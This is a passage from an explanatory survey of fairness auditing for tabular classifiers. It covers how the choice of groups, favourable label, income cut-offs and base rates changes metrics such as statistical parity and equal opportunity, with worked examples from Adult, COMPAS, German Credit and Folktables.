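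Swapping the groups reverses the sign of a difference but leaves its size unchanged. A statistical parity difference of −0.12 becomes +0.12, and both fail the ±0.1 test. Ratios are more sensitive to the order of the groups. If the lender approves 30% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio is 0.75 or 1.33 depending on which group comes first. A program that checks only whether the ratio is at least 0.8 will fail 0.75 and pass 1.33.

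The choice also affects averages over many tables. A mean signed difference over the 19 cases would not measure how women fare compared with men, because a negative value means a disadvantage for women in ten cases and for men in nine. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest avoids naming a privileged group, but the result does not show which group is worse off.

### Removing the column

Deleting the protected attribute before training often fails to remove bias because other columns, called proxies, contain some of the same information. Le Quy and colleagues give postcode as an example of a proxy for race. They also warn that deleting every column correlated with the attribute could leave too little information to predict the label. In Zhang and Chu's mortgage data, the models received no race, ethnicity or sex column, but the audit still found differences between groups.

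FairGround measures how much information about the attribute remains. The software takes away the protected column and trains a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, to predict it from the other non-protected columns. It then computes the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the forest gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the target group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. Suppose the target group is women, and three women get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while two men get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one woman and one man, and the woman has the higher score in five of them:

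AUC = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A value of 0.5 means the forest does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every woman above every man. FairGround also records each column's correlation with the attribute. A forest can detect more than these single-column correlations show, because several columns that are weakly related to sex, such as occupation, working hours and height, can together reveal it.

A high AUC shows only that a classifier could reconstruct the attribute. The proxies affect its decisions only if they also help predict the label. Simson and colleagues nevertheless found the AUC useful for predicting how well mitigation methods work.

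Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how much of a gap remains when the protected attribute no longer affects predictions. Their main model adds up separate effects for single columns and some pairs of columns, so they could set every effect involving sex to zero. This cut the gap in true positive rates by about two-thirds, from 0.128 to 0.043. The remaining third must come through other columns, which include height, weight and smoking. These figures suggest that proxies carry less than half of the disparity, although the paper concludes that they carry most of it.

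Removing the effects also lowered the share of people without a heart attack whom the model correctly left unflagged, from 67.9% to 64.8%. It widened the gap between men and women in how often a positive prediction was correct, from 0.038 to 0.083. These changes may understate the problem because the researchers edited a finished model. If they had deleted the column and retrained the model, the algorithm could have given the proxies more weight.

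### Changing the value instead

Another test keeps the column, changes a person's recorded sex, race or age, and checks whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* sets the protected information to the value of a privileged group, scores the person again, and flags decisions that change. It treats education, weekly hours and type of employer in the Adult dataset as merit, so it leaves them unchanged. But Le Quy and colleagues found that education and weekly hours both depend on sex in that dataset. About seven times as many men as women work more than 40 hours a week, although there are only twice as many men overall. The test therefore depends on a judgement that weekly hours are merit rather than a proxy for sex.

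Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, try every possible combination of protected values for each person and record the largest change in the predicted probability:

largest change = max over all altered values of |P(label given altered values and other columns) − P(label given actual values and other columns)|

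If a woman has a predicted probability of 0.30 and the probabilities for altered versions of her record range from 0.25 to 0.42, the largest change is 0.12. This change measures individual fairness, which compares the treatment of similar individuals instead of group averages.

One study tested 14 datasets using Bayesian networks, models that represent which columns depend directly on which others. It trained ten networks per dataset, each on a different nine-tenths of the rows. In eight datasets, including German Credit, the Dutch census and the diabetes table, the prediction did not depend on the protected attributes in any of the ten networks, so changing them had no effect. In Adult and KDD Census-Income, the prediction depended on them in all ten. In the remaining four datasets, the prediction did not depend on them in one network for COMPAS, one for the law school data, three for the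 violent-crime version of COMPAS, and five for Bank Marketing.

Antonucci and colleagues call a network fair by design if its predictions do not depend directly on the protected attribute, but this describes fairness only under their test, which changes that attribute's value in a record. In German Credit, 42.1% of customers aged 25 or under are bad credit risks, against 27.2% of older customers. Changing a customer's age does not change such a network's prediction, but younger customers can still get worse predictions if they differ in other columns the network uses, such as the state of their bank account. The test misses this difference, which a group audit can detect.

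Antonucci and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy was lower for people whose predictions could move further. They found this in the Adult dataset by sorting people into ten equal groups by the size of the possible change. For the eight datasets where no predictions moved, they forced the networks to use the protected attributes and found the same trend, though it was weaker where the networks predicted poorly. They propose using an ordinary model for people whose predictions hardly move and a fairness-constrained one for the rest. The relationship is only a correlation, and borderline cases may be both easier to shift and easier to get wrong.

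### Fixed defaults or a choice for each case

An audit of dozens of datasets needs default groups because nobody can consult the people affected by each dataset. Defaults also make studies comparable and limit researchers' freedom to try several groupings and publish the most convenient one. Zhang and Chu want the auditor, rather than the audited organisation, to declare the groups before scoring anyone.

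The objection to a default is that it can be consistent and still be wrong for the question being studied. For example, the age cut-off that Hirzel and Feffer use for German Credit is little help in checking whether lenders turn away pensioners. The same age gap would also call for a different response in hiring than in heart screening, where age is a medical risk factor and Bin Tareaf and colleagues could close the gap only by flagging many more healthy people.

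In an audit of a particular system, the law and the people affected should determine the groups. Default groups are hard to avoid in research across many tables, but an auditor can declare a default and a few alternatives in advance, such as separate race categories or a second age cut-off, and report results for all of them. FairGround's metadata help by recording how many groups a column had before merging, which shows where the default has discarded the most detail.

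## How the choice of favourable label changes the result

Before computing any gap, an auditor has to decide which outcome to call favourable and, if the outcome has more than two values, where to divide them into two classes. An auditor who predicts income, for example, has to decide that earning more is the good result and pick the amount that separates high earners from low earners. These decisions are easy to confuse because a single line of code often implements both, but they affect the metrics in different ways.

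### Flipping the label

Suppose the auditor of the lender in the opening section treats default, rather than repayment, as the favourable label. Nobody would do this deliberately with loans, but it shows which metrics depend on the choice. The borrowers and predictions stay the same, but true positives become true negatives, false positives become false negatives, and vice versa. Group A keeps the same four numbers because it has as many true positives as true negatives, and as many false positives as false negatives. Group B now has 74 true positives, 6 false negatives, 6 false positives and 14 true negatives.

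| Metric, group B compared with group A | Repayment favourable | Default favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Ratio of favourable prediction rates | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | +0.125 |
| Difference in false positive rates | −0.125 | +0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Predictive parity difference (false discovery rate) | +0.10 | −0.125 |
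| Difference in accuracy | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The statistical parity difference keeps its size and reverses its sign, because the favourable and unfavourable rates in each group add up to 1:

(1 − 0.20) − (1 − 0.50) = −(0.20 − 0.50) = +0.30

Even the sign may stay the same if the auditor defines the privileged group as the one that has the favourable label more often, because switching the favourable label then also swaps the groups. The difference in accuracy does not change, because accuracy counts correct predictions in both classes.

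The ratio is less stable than the difference. Switching the favourable label changes it from 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 to 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Some auditors avoid values above 1 by always dividing the smaller rate by the larger, which *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, calls the p-rule. That gives 0.625 after the switch, which still differs from 0.40. Both values fail the four-fifths rule, but in other tables the choice of label determines whether the ratio passes. In the KDD Census-Income data, 2.5% of women and 10.0% of men earn over $50,000, a ratio of 0.25, which fails. If the auditor calls the lower income class favourable, the rates are 97.5% and 90.0%, and the smaller divided by the larger is 0.92, which passes. The difference is 7.5 percentage points either way.

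Equal opportunity compares only people who have the favourable label, so flipping the label changes which people it compares. After the flip, it compares how often the lender correctly predicts default for borrowers who would not repay. The new true positive rate in each group is 1 minus the old false positive rate, which gives 0.80 in group A and 0.925 in group B. The gap of +0.125 is outside the ±0.1 interval, whereas the original gap of −0.10 was exactly at the limit.

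Flipping the favourable label does not affect equalized odds, because the metric uses both error rates and the flip only swaps the two gaps and reverses their signs. But Simson and colleagues give a formula for the equalized odds difference that includes only the true positive rate, so it measures equal opportunity and changes with the label. Predictive parity also changes, because after the flip it measures how often a prediction of default is wrong.

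In COMPAS, the choice of favourable label determines whether an equal opportunity audit detects the disparity ProPublica reported, which concerned the high-risk scores of defendants who did not reoffend. If not reoffending is the favourable label, this disparity is a gap in true positive rates, which the audit compares. If reoffending is the positive class, as in Chouldechova's paper, the audit instead compares how often reoffenders get a high-risk score, and ProPublica's finding appears only in the false positive rates.

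Such a flip can happen by accident, because many programs treat the value 1 as the positive class. In four of the 20 tables in the suite by Hirzel and Feffer, the favourable value is 0: the two COMPAS tables, Communities and Crime, and the Taiwanese credit card data. Lale, the software library that contains the suite, sets this value by hand in its source code for the credit card data, where 1 means that the customer defaults. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues prevent the mistake by recoding all 30 of their cases so that 1 is favourable.

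### When the favourable label is rare

Flipping the favourable label can also change how reliable a metric is. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, computed six metrics for every possible pair of confusion matrices with 56 people in total, more than 553 million pairs. Differences between groups in accuracy and favourable prediction rates behaved the same way whichever class was rarer, but differences in true positive rates, false positive rates and precision did not. For instance, if each group has only one person with the favourable label, each true positive rate must be 0 or 1, so the equal opportunity difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a perfect score of 0 is quite likely by chance.

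Brzezinski and colleagues treated every pair of matrices as equally probable, which is not true of real classifiers, and they acknowledge that such a small total exaggerates the problem. They therefore also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, with the share of high earners ranging from 1% to 99%. Equal opportunity became unstable when high earners were scarce, and the gap in false positive rates became unstable when low earners were scarce. In a table where 2% of people have the favourable label, switching which label counts as favourable would therefore make equal opportunity look steadier, although the classifier is the same.

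*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) found a related pattern in how easily bias in the data can distort each metric. On Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, the most fragile metric was the gap in how often positive predictions are correct. On German Credit, the law school data, Ricci and Student Performance, two of the most fragile were the gap in false negative rates and the gap in how often negative predictions are correct. Swapping the favourable and unfavourable labels turns the gap for positive predictions into the gap for negative ones, so an auditor who reports only one may be reporting the more fragile one.

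### Tables where the good outcome is disputable

A person who can repay a loan benefits from approval, so the good label and the good decision match. They can differ in a diagnosis, because heart disease is bad to have, but a patient who has it benefits when a classifier detects it. For a healthy patient, the same prediction causes worry and unnecessary tests.

Hirzel and Feffer set the favourable value to 1 in their heart disease table, which presumably means that the patient has the disease, since Lale's documentation describes the task as predicting heart disease. With this label, an equal opportunity audit compares the share of sick patients that the classifier finds in each group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues made the same choice in their heart attack study, so their gap of 0.128 between the sexes concerns missed cases. If health were the favourable label, the audit would compare the share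 of healthy patients who avoid a false alarm. Both comparisons matter, but in screening for a dangerous disease a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm.

Statistical parity is harder to defend here under either label. In Hirzel and Feffer's table, the favourable rates of the two age groups have a ratio of 0.589 before anyone trains a classifier. An automatic check against a threshold of 0.8 would flag one group as disadvantaged, but that group may be healthier.

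In other tables, it is less clear who benefits from the favourable label. Simson and colleagues told their annotators to record the value that is good for a person affected by a system built on the data. This rule is sensible, but the annotator has to imagine the system. Hirzel and Feffer treat the value 1 as favourable in three tables used to predict the use of medical care. If 1 means high use, that choice makes sense for a programme that offers heavy users extra care, but not for an insurer that would charge them more. (Use of care may also be a poor measure of need, which is a separate problem.) In Bank Marketing, the favourable outcome is a successful sales call, which is more clearly good for the bank than for the customer.

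In the Folktables tasks, label 1 marks the event to predict, such as a long commute or an unchanged address, whether or not it is good. In the insurance task, public insurance is better than none, but label 0 also includes people with private insurance. An auditor can still measure gaps between groups on these tasks, but needs further argument to call a lower rate of label 1 a disadvantage.

### The $50,000 line in Adult

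The best-known study of the second decision is a 2021 experiment by Ding and colleagues. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and the $50,000 threshold in Adult was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. The label therefore separates a fairly well-paid minority from everyone else, and few black people or women are in that minority.

The position of the $50,000 threshold mostly explains why a logistic regression model trained on Adult is more accurate for black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for people overall (85%), even though classifiers are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups. Judging by the percentiles, always guessing "$50,000 or less" would be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of black people and 89% of women. The model improves on that guess by about 9 percentage points overall but by less than 4 for either group.

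Ding and colleagues had recovered the exact incomes behind the dataset, so they could vary the income cut-off from about $6,000 to about $70,000 while keeping the same people and columns. For each cut-off, they trained boosted trees on 32,094 people and tested them on another 13,755. Accuracy, the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference all varied substantially with the cut-off.

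They then applied three bias mitigation methods to the classifier at each cut-off. One transforms the data before training, one adds a fairness constraint during training, and one adjusts the finished predictions. Equalizing the groups' favourable prediction rates or their true positive rates reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tested only the standard version of Adult would have underestimated this loss of accuracy.

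The conflict between fairness criteria also varied with the cut-off. When the method that acts during training enforced statistical parity, the remaining gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, so few people had the favourable label that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became too wide for a useful comparison of the methods. Brzezinski and colleagues later described this instability.

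Ding and colleagues chose the settings for the first method, and some of those for the boosted trees, by their performance at $50,000, so some of the poorer results at other cut-offs may come from settings that do not suit them. The choice of settings does not affect the percentiles, and it is unlikely to explain all the variation, since the methods that act during and after training largely used standard settings.

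The newer income task in Folktables keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, but the threshold is now lower in the income distribution, near the 63rd percentile of the people included in the 2018 data. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on both datasets. In the 1994 data, the true positive rate was 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for black people, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. In the 2018 data, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. They concluded that neither more data nor the passage of time necessarily reduces disparities. That conclusion is reasonable, but some of the increase may come from the change in the threshold's relative position.

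### Why the gap is often largest in the middle

Part of this variation is arithmetic. If a group's favourable label is an income above some cut-off t, the difference in base rates is

(share of group B above t) − (share of group A above t)

Nearly everyone in both groups is above a very low cut-off and below a very high one, so the difference between the groups' shares approaches zero at both ends. The incomes below are for two hypothetical groups. Each ratio divides the smaller share by the larger.

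| Cut-off | Group A above | Group B above | Difference | Ratio of shares above | Ratio of shares below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 95% | 90% | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| $25,000 | 60% | 35% | −0.25 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| $50,000 | 20% | 8% | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| $100,000 | 3% | 1% | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The difference between the groups' shares above the income threshold is largest at $25,000. The ratio of those shares is furthest from 1 at $100,000, where the difference is almost zero, and the ratio of the shares below the threshold is furthest from 1 at $10,000. An auditor could therefore use the same income data to call the groups nearly equal or very unequal, depending on the threshold and measure chosen.

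The sampling experiment by Brzezinski and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed the proportion of high earners but kept it equal for men and women, and the statistical parity difference stayed fairly stable. The measured gap varied much more when Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold, which changed the difference between the groups' base rates.

In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) repeated the threshold test on more data. They mainly studied how anonymizing records affects fairness, but they also trained models on the original records. They divided the incomes in Adult and in the Folktables income task at every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. For COMPAS, they used the commercial risk score as the outcome and divided it at each value from 1 to 9, so the classifier was predicting that score instead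 of reoffending. They repeated each experiment 40 times and examined gaps by gender and by race.

The gaps between groups in favourable prediction rates and true positive rates were largest when the cut-off for the favourable label was near the middle. Anonymization widened these gaps, but they still varied with the cut-off in much the same way. Arcolezi and colleagues report smaller gaps with cut-offs below the 30th or above the 70th percentile. They advise against dividing an outcome at its median and recommend testing several cut-offs.

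Testing several cut-offs is good advice, but an audit should not avoid those in the middle. Adult's cut-off is at the 76th percentile, within the range that Arcolezi and colleagues prefer, but Ding and colleagues criticized it because it often understates disparities. Moving the cut-off to where the disparity is small does not help the people in the data. It also leaves fewer cases in one class, which makes some metrics less reliable. If the classifier will inform a real decision, the audit should use that decision's cut-off, such as the minimum income for a loan, even if the disparity there is large.

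Researchers still use both fixed and median income cut-offs, sometimes in the same study. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested bias mitigation methods on synthetic records that protect privacy. It kept the $50,000 cut-off for Adult but split the Folktables data for Utah at the median income, $38,000, although Arcolezi had co-written the advice against median splits a year earlier. A large initial gap can be useful for testing mitigation methods because it leaves more room for improvement. But when the cut-offs differ, differences between the Adult and Folktables results reflect the cut-off as well as the state and the year.

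### Reducing several categories to two

Many outcomes other than amounts of money also have more than two values. Researchers reduce them to two partly because many mitigation methods accept only two. Another reason, according to Angelozzi and Arcolezi, is that most definitions of group fairness assume two labels.

Reducing an outcome to two classes can put very different people in the same class. In the heart disease data, the outcome runs from 0, meaning no disease, to 4. According to AIM-AHEAD's *Heart Disease* page, experiments on the Cleveland records have concentrated on separating 0 from the other four values. With that split, missing a patient with a value of 1 lowers the true positive rate as much as missing one with a value of 4. If a classifier missed mostly 1s among men and mostly 4s among women, the equal opportunity difference could be zero even though the women's missed cases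 were more serious.

The employment task in Folktables gives label 1 to only one of the census column's six values, civilians who were at work. Label 0 covers unemployed people and people outside the labour force, but also members of the armed forces and civilians with a job who were not at work, such as those on parental leave. An auditor who reads label 0 as "has no job" would misinterpret any gap between men and women that comes from differences in leave or military service.

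Hirzel and Feffer's functions automatically split numerical outcomes into favourable and unfavourable. A final grade of at least 10 counts as favourable for the Portuguese pupils, as does an undergraduate average above 3 for the law students. The functions also delete the column from which they derived the label, since a classifier could otherwise work out the label from it. In the nursery table, only one of the five possible outcomes, "spec_prior", counts as favourable, so a child with the second-best outcome gets the same label as a child with the worst.

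### Defaults and alternatives

When a table has no recorded favourable label, FairGround can set the most common label against all the others. This always works, but the classes then have no fixed meaning. Ding and colleagues chose 20 minutes as the threshold for the commuting task because it was the national median, so the more common label could easily be the long commute in one state and the short one in another. If a program coded the more common label as 1 in each state, equal opportunity would be measured on long commuters in some states and short commuters in others, and an average over the states would mean little.

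A recorded favourable label is therefore the better default for an audit, while the frequency split is better for checking that a method runs on many kinds of data. The choice of label affects only some metrics. If an auditor reports the signed gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates separately, readers can work out equal opportunity under either label. For predictive parity, they also need the share of unfavourable predictions that are wrong in each group.

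For numerical outcomes, the auditor can declare a main cut-off in advance and also report the gaps at several others. Folktables makes this easy because users can change the income cut-off. Auditors can't do this when the publisher released only the two classes, as with the public version of Adult.

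## Disparities already present in the data

Part of a measured gap between groups can predate the classifier, because the groups' recorded outcomes already differ. The size of this part depends on the fairness metric.

### Base rates and a perfect classifier

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, express a group's rate of favourable predictions in terms of its base rate, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

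rate of favourable predictions = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so each group's rate of favourable predictions equals its base rate. The statistical parity difference therefore equals the difference in base rates, while the equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity differences are all zero.

If a classifier makes mistakes but has the same error rates in both groups, the formula gives

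statistical parity difference = [base rate(B) − base rate(A)] × (TPR − FPR)

The lender's groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.20. If both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the statistical parity difference is (0.20 − 0.50) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.18. A classifier that guesses at random has equal TPR and FPR, so its difference is zero. A small difference can therefore occur simply because the classifier has learned little.

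A classifier can also widen the gap. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B repay, and group is the only column that helps predict repayment. The most accurate rule approves everyone in A and nobody in B, which turns a base-rate difference of −0.10 into a statistical parity difference of −1.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, report base rates for several popular tabular datasets and the equal opportunity difference of a logistic regression trained without the protected attribute. They subtract in the opposite order, so the signs below are reversed.

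| Table and protected attribute | Base rate, privileged | Base rate, unprivileged | Difference in base rates | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.55 | −0.33 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Adult, sex | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| German Credit, age | 0.73 | 0.58 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.61 | 0.48 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
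| Folktables employment, race | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The gaps in the last column come from classifier mistakes, since a perfect classifier would have only zeros there. They are mostly larger where base rates differ more. This is probably because a classifier gives low scores to people who resemble a group with a low base rate, and so misses more of that group's members who do have the favourable label. COMPAS doesn't fit the pattern well, and six rows from five tables are too few to establish a rule.

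A difference in base rates does not show why the groups differ. Le Quy and colleagues infer that a table is biased if their network of dependencies contains any path from the protected attribute to the label. That test would flag both an unfair label and an accurately recorded difference in health.

### Unequal errors with equal base rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group repays, and the lender's only useful column is a savings record that correctly predicts whether someone will repay for 90% of people in group A but only 70% in group B. If the lender approves everyone with a good record and rejects everyone else, it makes the wrong decision for 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

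| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rate of favourable predictions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

Statistical parity holds but equal opportunity fails, which is the reverse of the perfect classifier's result. No algorithm could classify group B more accurately from this column.

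Unequal noise can also produce a statistical parity gap. Suppose 40% of each group repays, and the columns predict repayment perfectly in group A but not at all in group B. The most accurate rule then approves 40% of A and no one in B, because each person in B is more likely to default than to repay.

Group size can also determine which group an algorithm makes mistakes about. Suppose the lender has 900 borrowers in A and 100 in B, and half of each group repays. Borrowers in A repay if they earn over $30,000, and borrowers in B repay if they earn over $20,000. A quarter of each group earns between the two amounts. An algorithm limited to one cut-off makes 25 mistakes at $30,000 and 225 at $20,000, so it uses $30,000. It then approves everyone in A who would repay but only half of those in B. With the group sizes swapped, it would use $20,000, and its mistakes would be approving people in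 A who would not repay. An algorithm that could use a different cut-off for each group would make no mistakes in either case, so the gap depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

### Smaller groups and larger samples

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much group size matters by removing members of the unprivileged group from the training data but not from the test data. In a separate experiment, they removed no one and instead changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones. The table gives the absolute equal opportunity difference, averaged over ten runs.

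| Table and protected attribute | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
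| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Changing a fifth of the favourable labels in Adult widened the gap between men and women as much as removing every woman did, while removing 80% of the women had almost no effect. Faulty labels did the most harm in datasets where other columns revealed the protected attribute. In Adult and in Communities and Crime, a model could predict the attribute with an AUC above 0.93, so the classifier could learn the false labels as a pattern specific to one group. In COMPAS and Folktables, where the AUC was below 0.70, the false labels also lowered the privileged group's true positive rate.

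The experiment has limits. Removing 80% of the women in Adult still leaves over 2,000 for training, which is plenty for a logistic regression. In German Credit, the test set has only about 11 younger customers with good credit, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs. Any faults in the original labels also remain in the test data.

*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) also found that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and suggested that extra records cannot compensate when one group is much harder to learn.

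Ding and colleagues reached a similar view in 2021, after finding a wider racial gap in true positive rates with the much larger 2018 census data than with the 1994 data. They contrasted this with face recognition, where IBM reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women after retraining on more varied pictures. A picture usually contains enough information to get the answer right, so errors can approach zero in every group. Age, occupation and working hours do not fully determine income, so some errors remain no matter how many rows the data has.

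### Comparing the labels with the predictions

Auditors could save time if they could predict how unfair a trained classifier would be from the training labels alone. In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) tested this by computing the statistical parity difference and the ratio of favourable rates on both the training labels and the classifier's predictions.

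They used five tables: German Credit, COMPAS, Adult, Bank Marketing and a medical expenditure survey. The first three had two protected attributes each and the other two had one, which gave eight pairs of table and attribute. For each pair, they trained four kinds of model 50 times on different random splits, using three-quarters of the rows for training, for a total of 8 × 4 × 50 = 1,600 evaluation cycles. For each pair and model, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the label metric and the prediction metric over the 50 runs.

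Shome and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between the gap in a sample's labels and the gap in the classifier's predictions when they used only 60% of the training rows. When they used all the rows, most of the correlations were weak. They conclude that models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in the labels.

A simpler explanation for the weak correlation is that large random samples from one table are nearly identical, so the label metric hardly varies. By a rough calculation, the base-rate difference between men and women in Adult changes by only about 0.002 between splits. Random variation in training and testing can easily hide the effect of such a small change, even if every classifier reproduces the gap in full. Splitting the data may also weaken the correlation, because a training set with an unusually large gap leaves a test set with an unusually small one.

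The study therefore shows that label metrics can warn, with little computation, when new training data differ from the old. It does not show how well the labels predict a classifier's gap from one table to another. Shome and colleagues state that a model can't be biased if its training data are unbiased, but the example with equal base rates of 40% is an exception.

The label metric also ignores the other columns. When Shome and colleagues varied the number of columns, they found no clear relationship between the label and prediction metrics, since adding a column can change the predictions but not the base rates. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, propose a measure that does take the columns into account:

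data disparity = average of P(favourable label given columns) in group B − the same average in group A

These probabilities are the true ones in the population, not a particular model's output. If the group can be determined exactly from the columns, the measure equals the difference in base rates. If the columns are unrelated to the group, the measure is zero, because both groups have the same average probability. The measure therefore shows how much of the base-rate difference can carry over into decisions based on the columns.

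Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Rudoler and colleagues estimate them with machine learning and then correct for the bias this introduces. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true value more often than intervals based on one fitted model, and less often indicated unfairness in a population that had none.

### The limit set by the data

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, divide discrimination into two parts. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data distribution, and no choice of algorithm can remove it. Epistemic discrimination comes from decisions made while developing the model. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ask how accurate any classifier could be while keeping a fairness gap within a tolerance α:

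limit(α) = highest accuracy of any classifier whose gap is at most α

The limit describes the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the difference between this limit and the accuracy of an actual classifier with the same gap.

In the savings-record example, assume that the two groups are equally large and the lender may use a different rule for each. Without a fairness constraint, the best accuracy is the average of 90% and 70%, which is 80%, and the equalized odds difference is 0.20. The lender can't improve its decisions in group B, so it can reduce the difference to zero only by making worse decisions in group A, until both groups have 70% accuracy. For a difference of α between 0 and 0.20, the best accuracy is 0.70 + α/2. At α = 0.10 this is 75%, so a classifier with that difference and an accuracy of 72% has an epistemic shortfall of 3 percentage points. If the lender isn't allowed to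 use group membership, it can reduce the difference to zero only by ignoring the savings record, which lowers accuracy to 50%.

Real tables allow too many classifiers to check one by one, so Wang and colleagues search over the groups' confusion matrices, which are enough to compute both accuracy and the gap. With two groups and two labels, these matrices have only eight entries in total. But the available columns rule out many confusion matrices. In the example, no classifier can have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in group B.

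To exclude the impossible matrices, they use a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Imagine a gambler who can choose among several bets, each with a set payoff for every combination of group and true label. A gambler who sees only the classifier's prediction can't win more on average than one who sees all the columns, because the classifier computed the prediction from those columns:

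average winnings from the best bet given the prediction ≤ average winnings from the best bet given the columns

A set of confusion matrices is achievable exactly when the inequality holds for every possible choice of bets. There are infinitely many choices, so the algorithm adds them gradually. It finds the most accurate matrices that meet the tolerance, looks for the bets that violate the inequality most, adds them as a constraint and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds with six bets in each constraint. Because the algorithm checks only some of the bets, its answer is an upper bound on the true limit, apart from estimation error. Without the theorem, the bound was close to 100% accuracy at every tolerance, which made it useless.

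Wang and colleagues computed the limit on accuracy at a given level of fairness for Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a survey of US high school students, and compared it with the results of five bias mitigation methods. The best methods came close to the limit on all four datasets. They concluded that new methods could improve little on these standard datasets, at least by this measure.

The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. They trained the classifiers on each full table and drew the test data from the same rows, treating the table as the entire population. This removes sampling error, which matters in practice for a table of 1,000 people. They also used only some of the columns and grouped values such as age into bands, so the limit applies only to that reduced table. A new column that predicts repayment in group B would raise the limit. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded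 label, even where that label is wrong.

Later work describes the limit more simply. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best classifiers apply group-specific cut-offs to the true probability of the favourable label. Some of these rules have an upper cut-off, so they reject the people with the highest probabilities, which would be hard to defend to them. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses measures from information theory to derive a limit for equalized odds, and tests a training method based on that limit using census data about occupations.

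The result on cut-offs fits a conjecture by Ding and colleagues. They suspected that no method would do better on the Folktables tasks than adjusting each group's cut-off on a well-tuned model, because they believed such models were already near the lowest possible error.

### How missing values lower the limit

The standard tables have few missing values, so Wang and colleagues erased entries at random. The probability of erasing each entry was 10% for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and black defendants in COMPAS. They then filled each gap with the column's most common value.

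As more entries were missing from one group's data, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy a leading mitigation method could reach at a given level of fairness. The savings-record example shows why. If group B's record is right for 60% of people instead of 70%, equalized odds forces accuracy in both groups down to 60%. A mitigation method can close the gap only by making predictions worse for the group with better records. Collecting the missing information would help more than applying another algorithm.

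The loss may not be entirely aleatoric. Wang and colleagues computed the limit after filling each missing entry with the most common value, which was itself a choice made in development. A woman whose marital status is missing then looks the same as one with the most common status. Marking the entry as missing would have kept the two apart and might have given a higher limit. The researchers also erased entries at random within each group, whereas people in real data may leave out an answer for reasons related to the outcome.

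### Variation between states

Disparities in the data also depend on where the data come from. In 2021 Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on the Folktables income task separately for each US state and applied three mitigation methods. Transforming the data before training reduced the statistical parity difference by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others, so a researcher with data from only one state could misjudge how much accuracy the method loses elsewhere.

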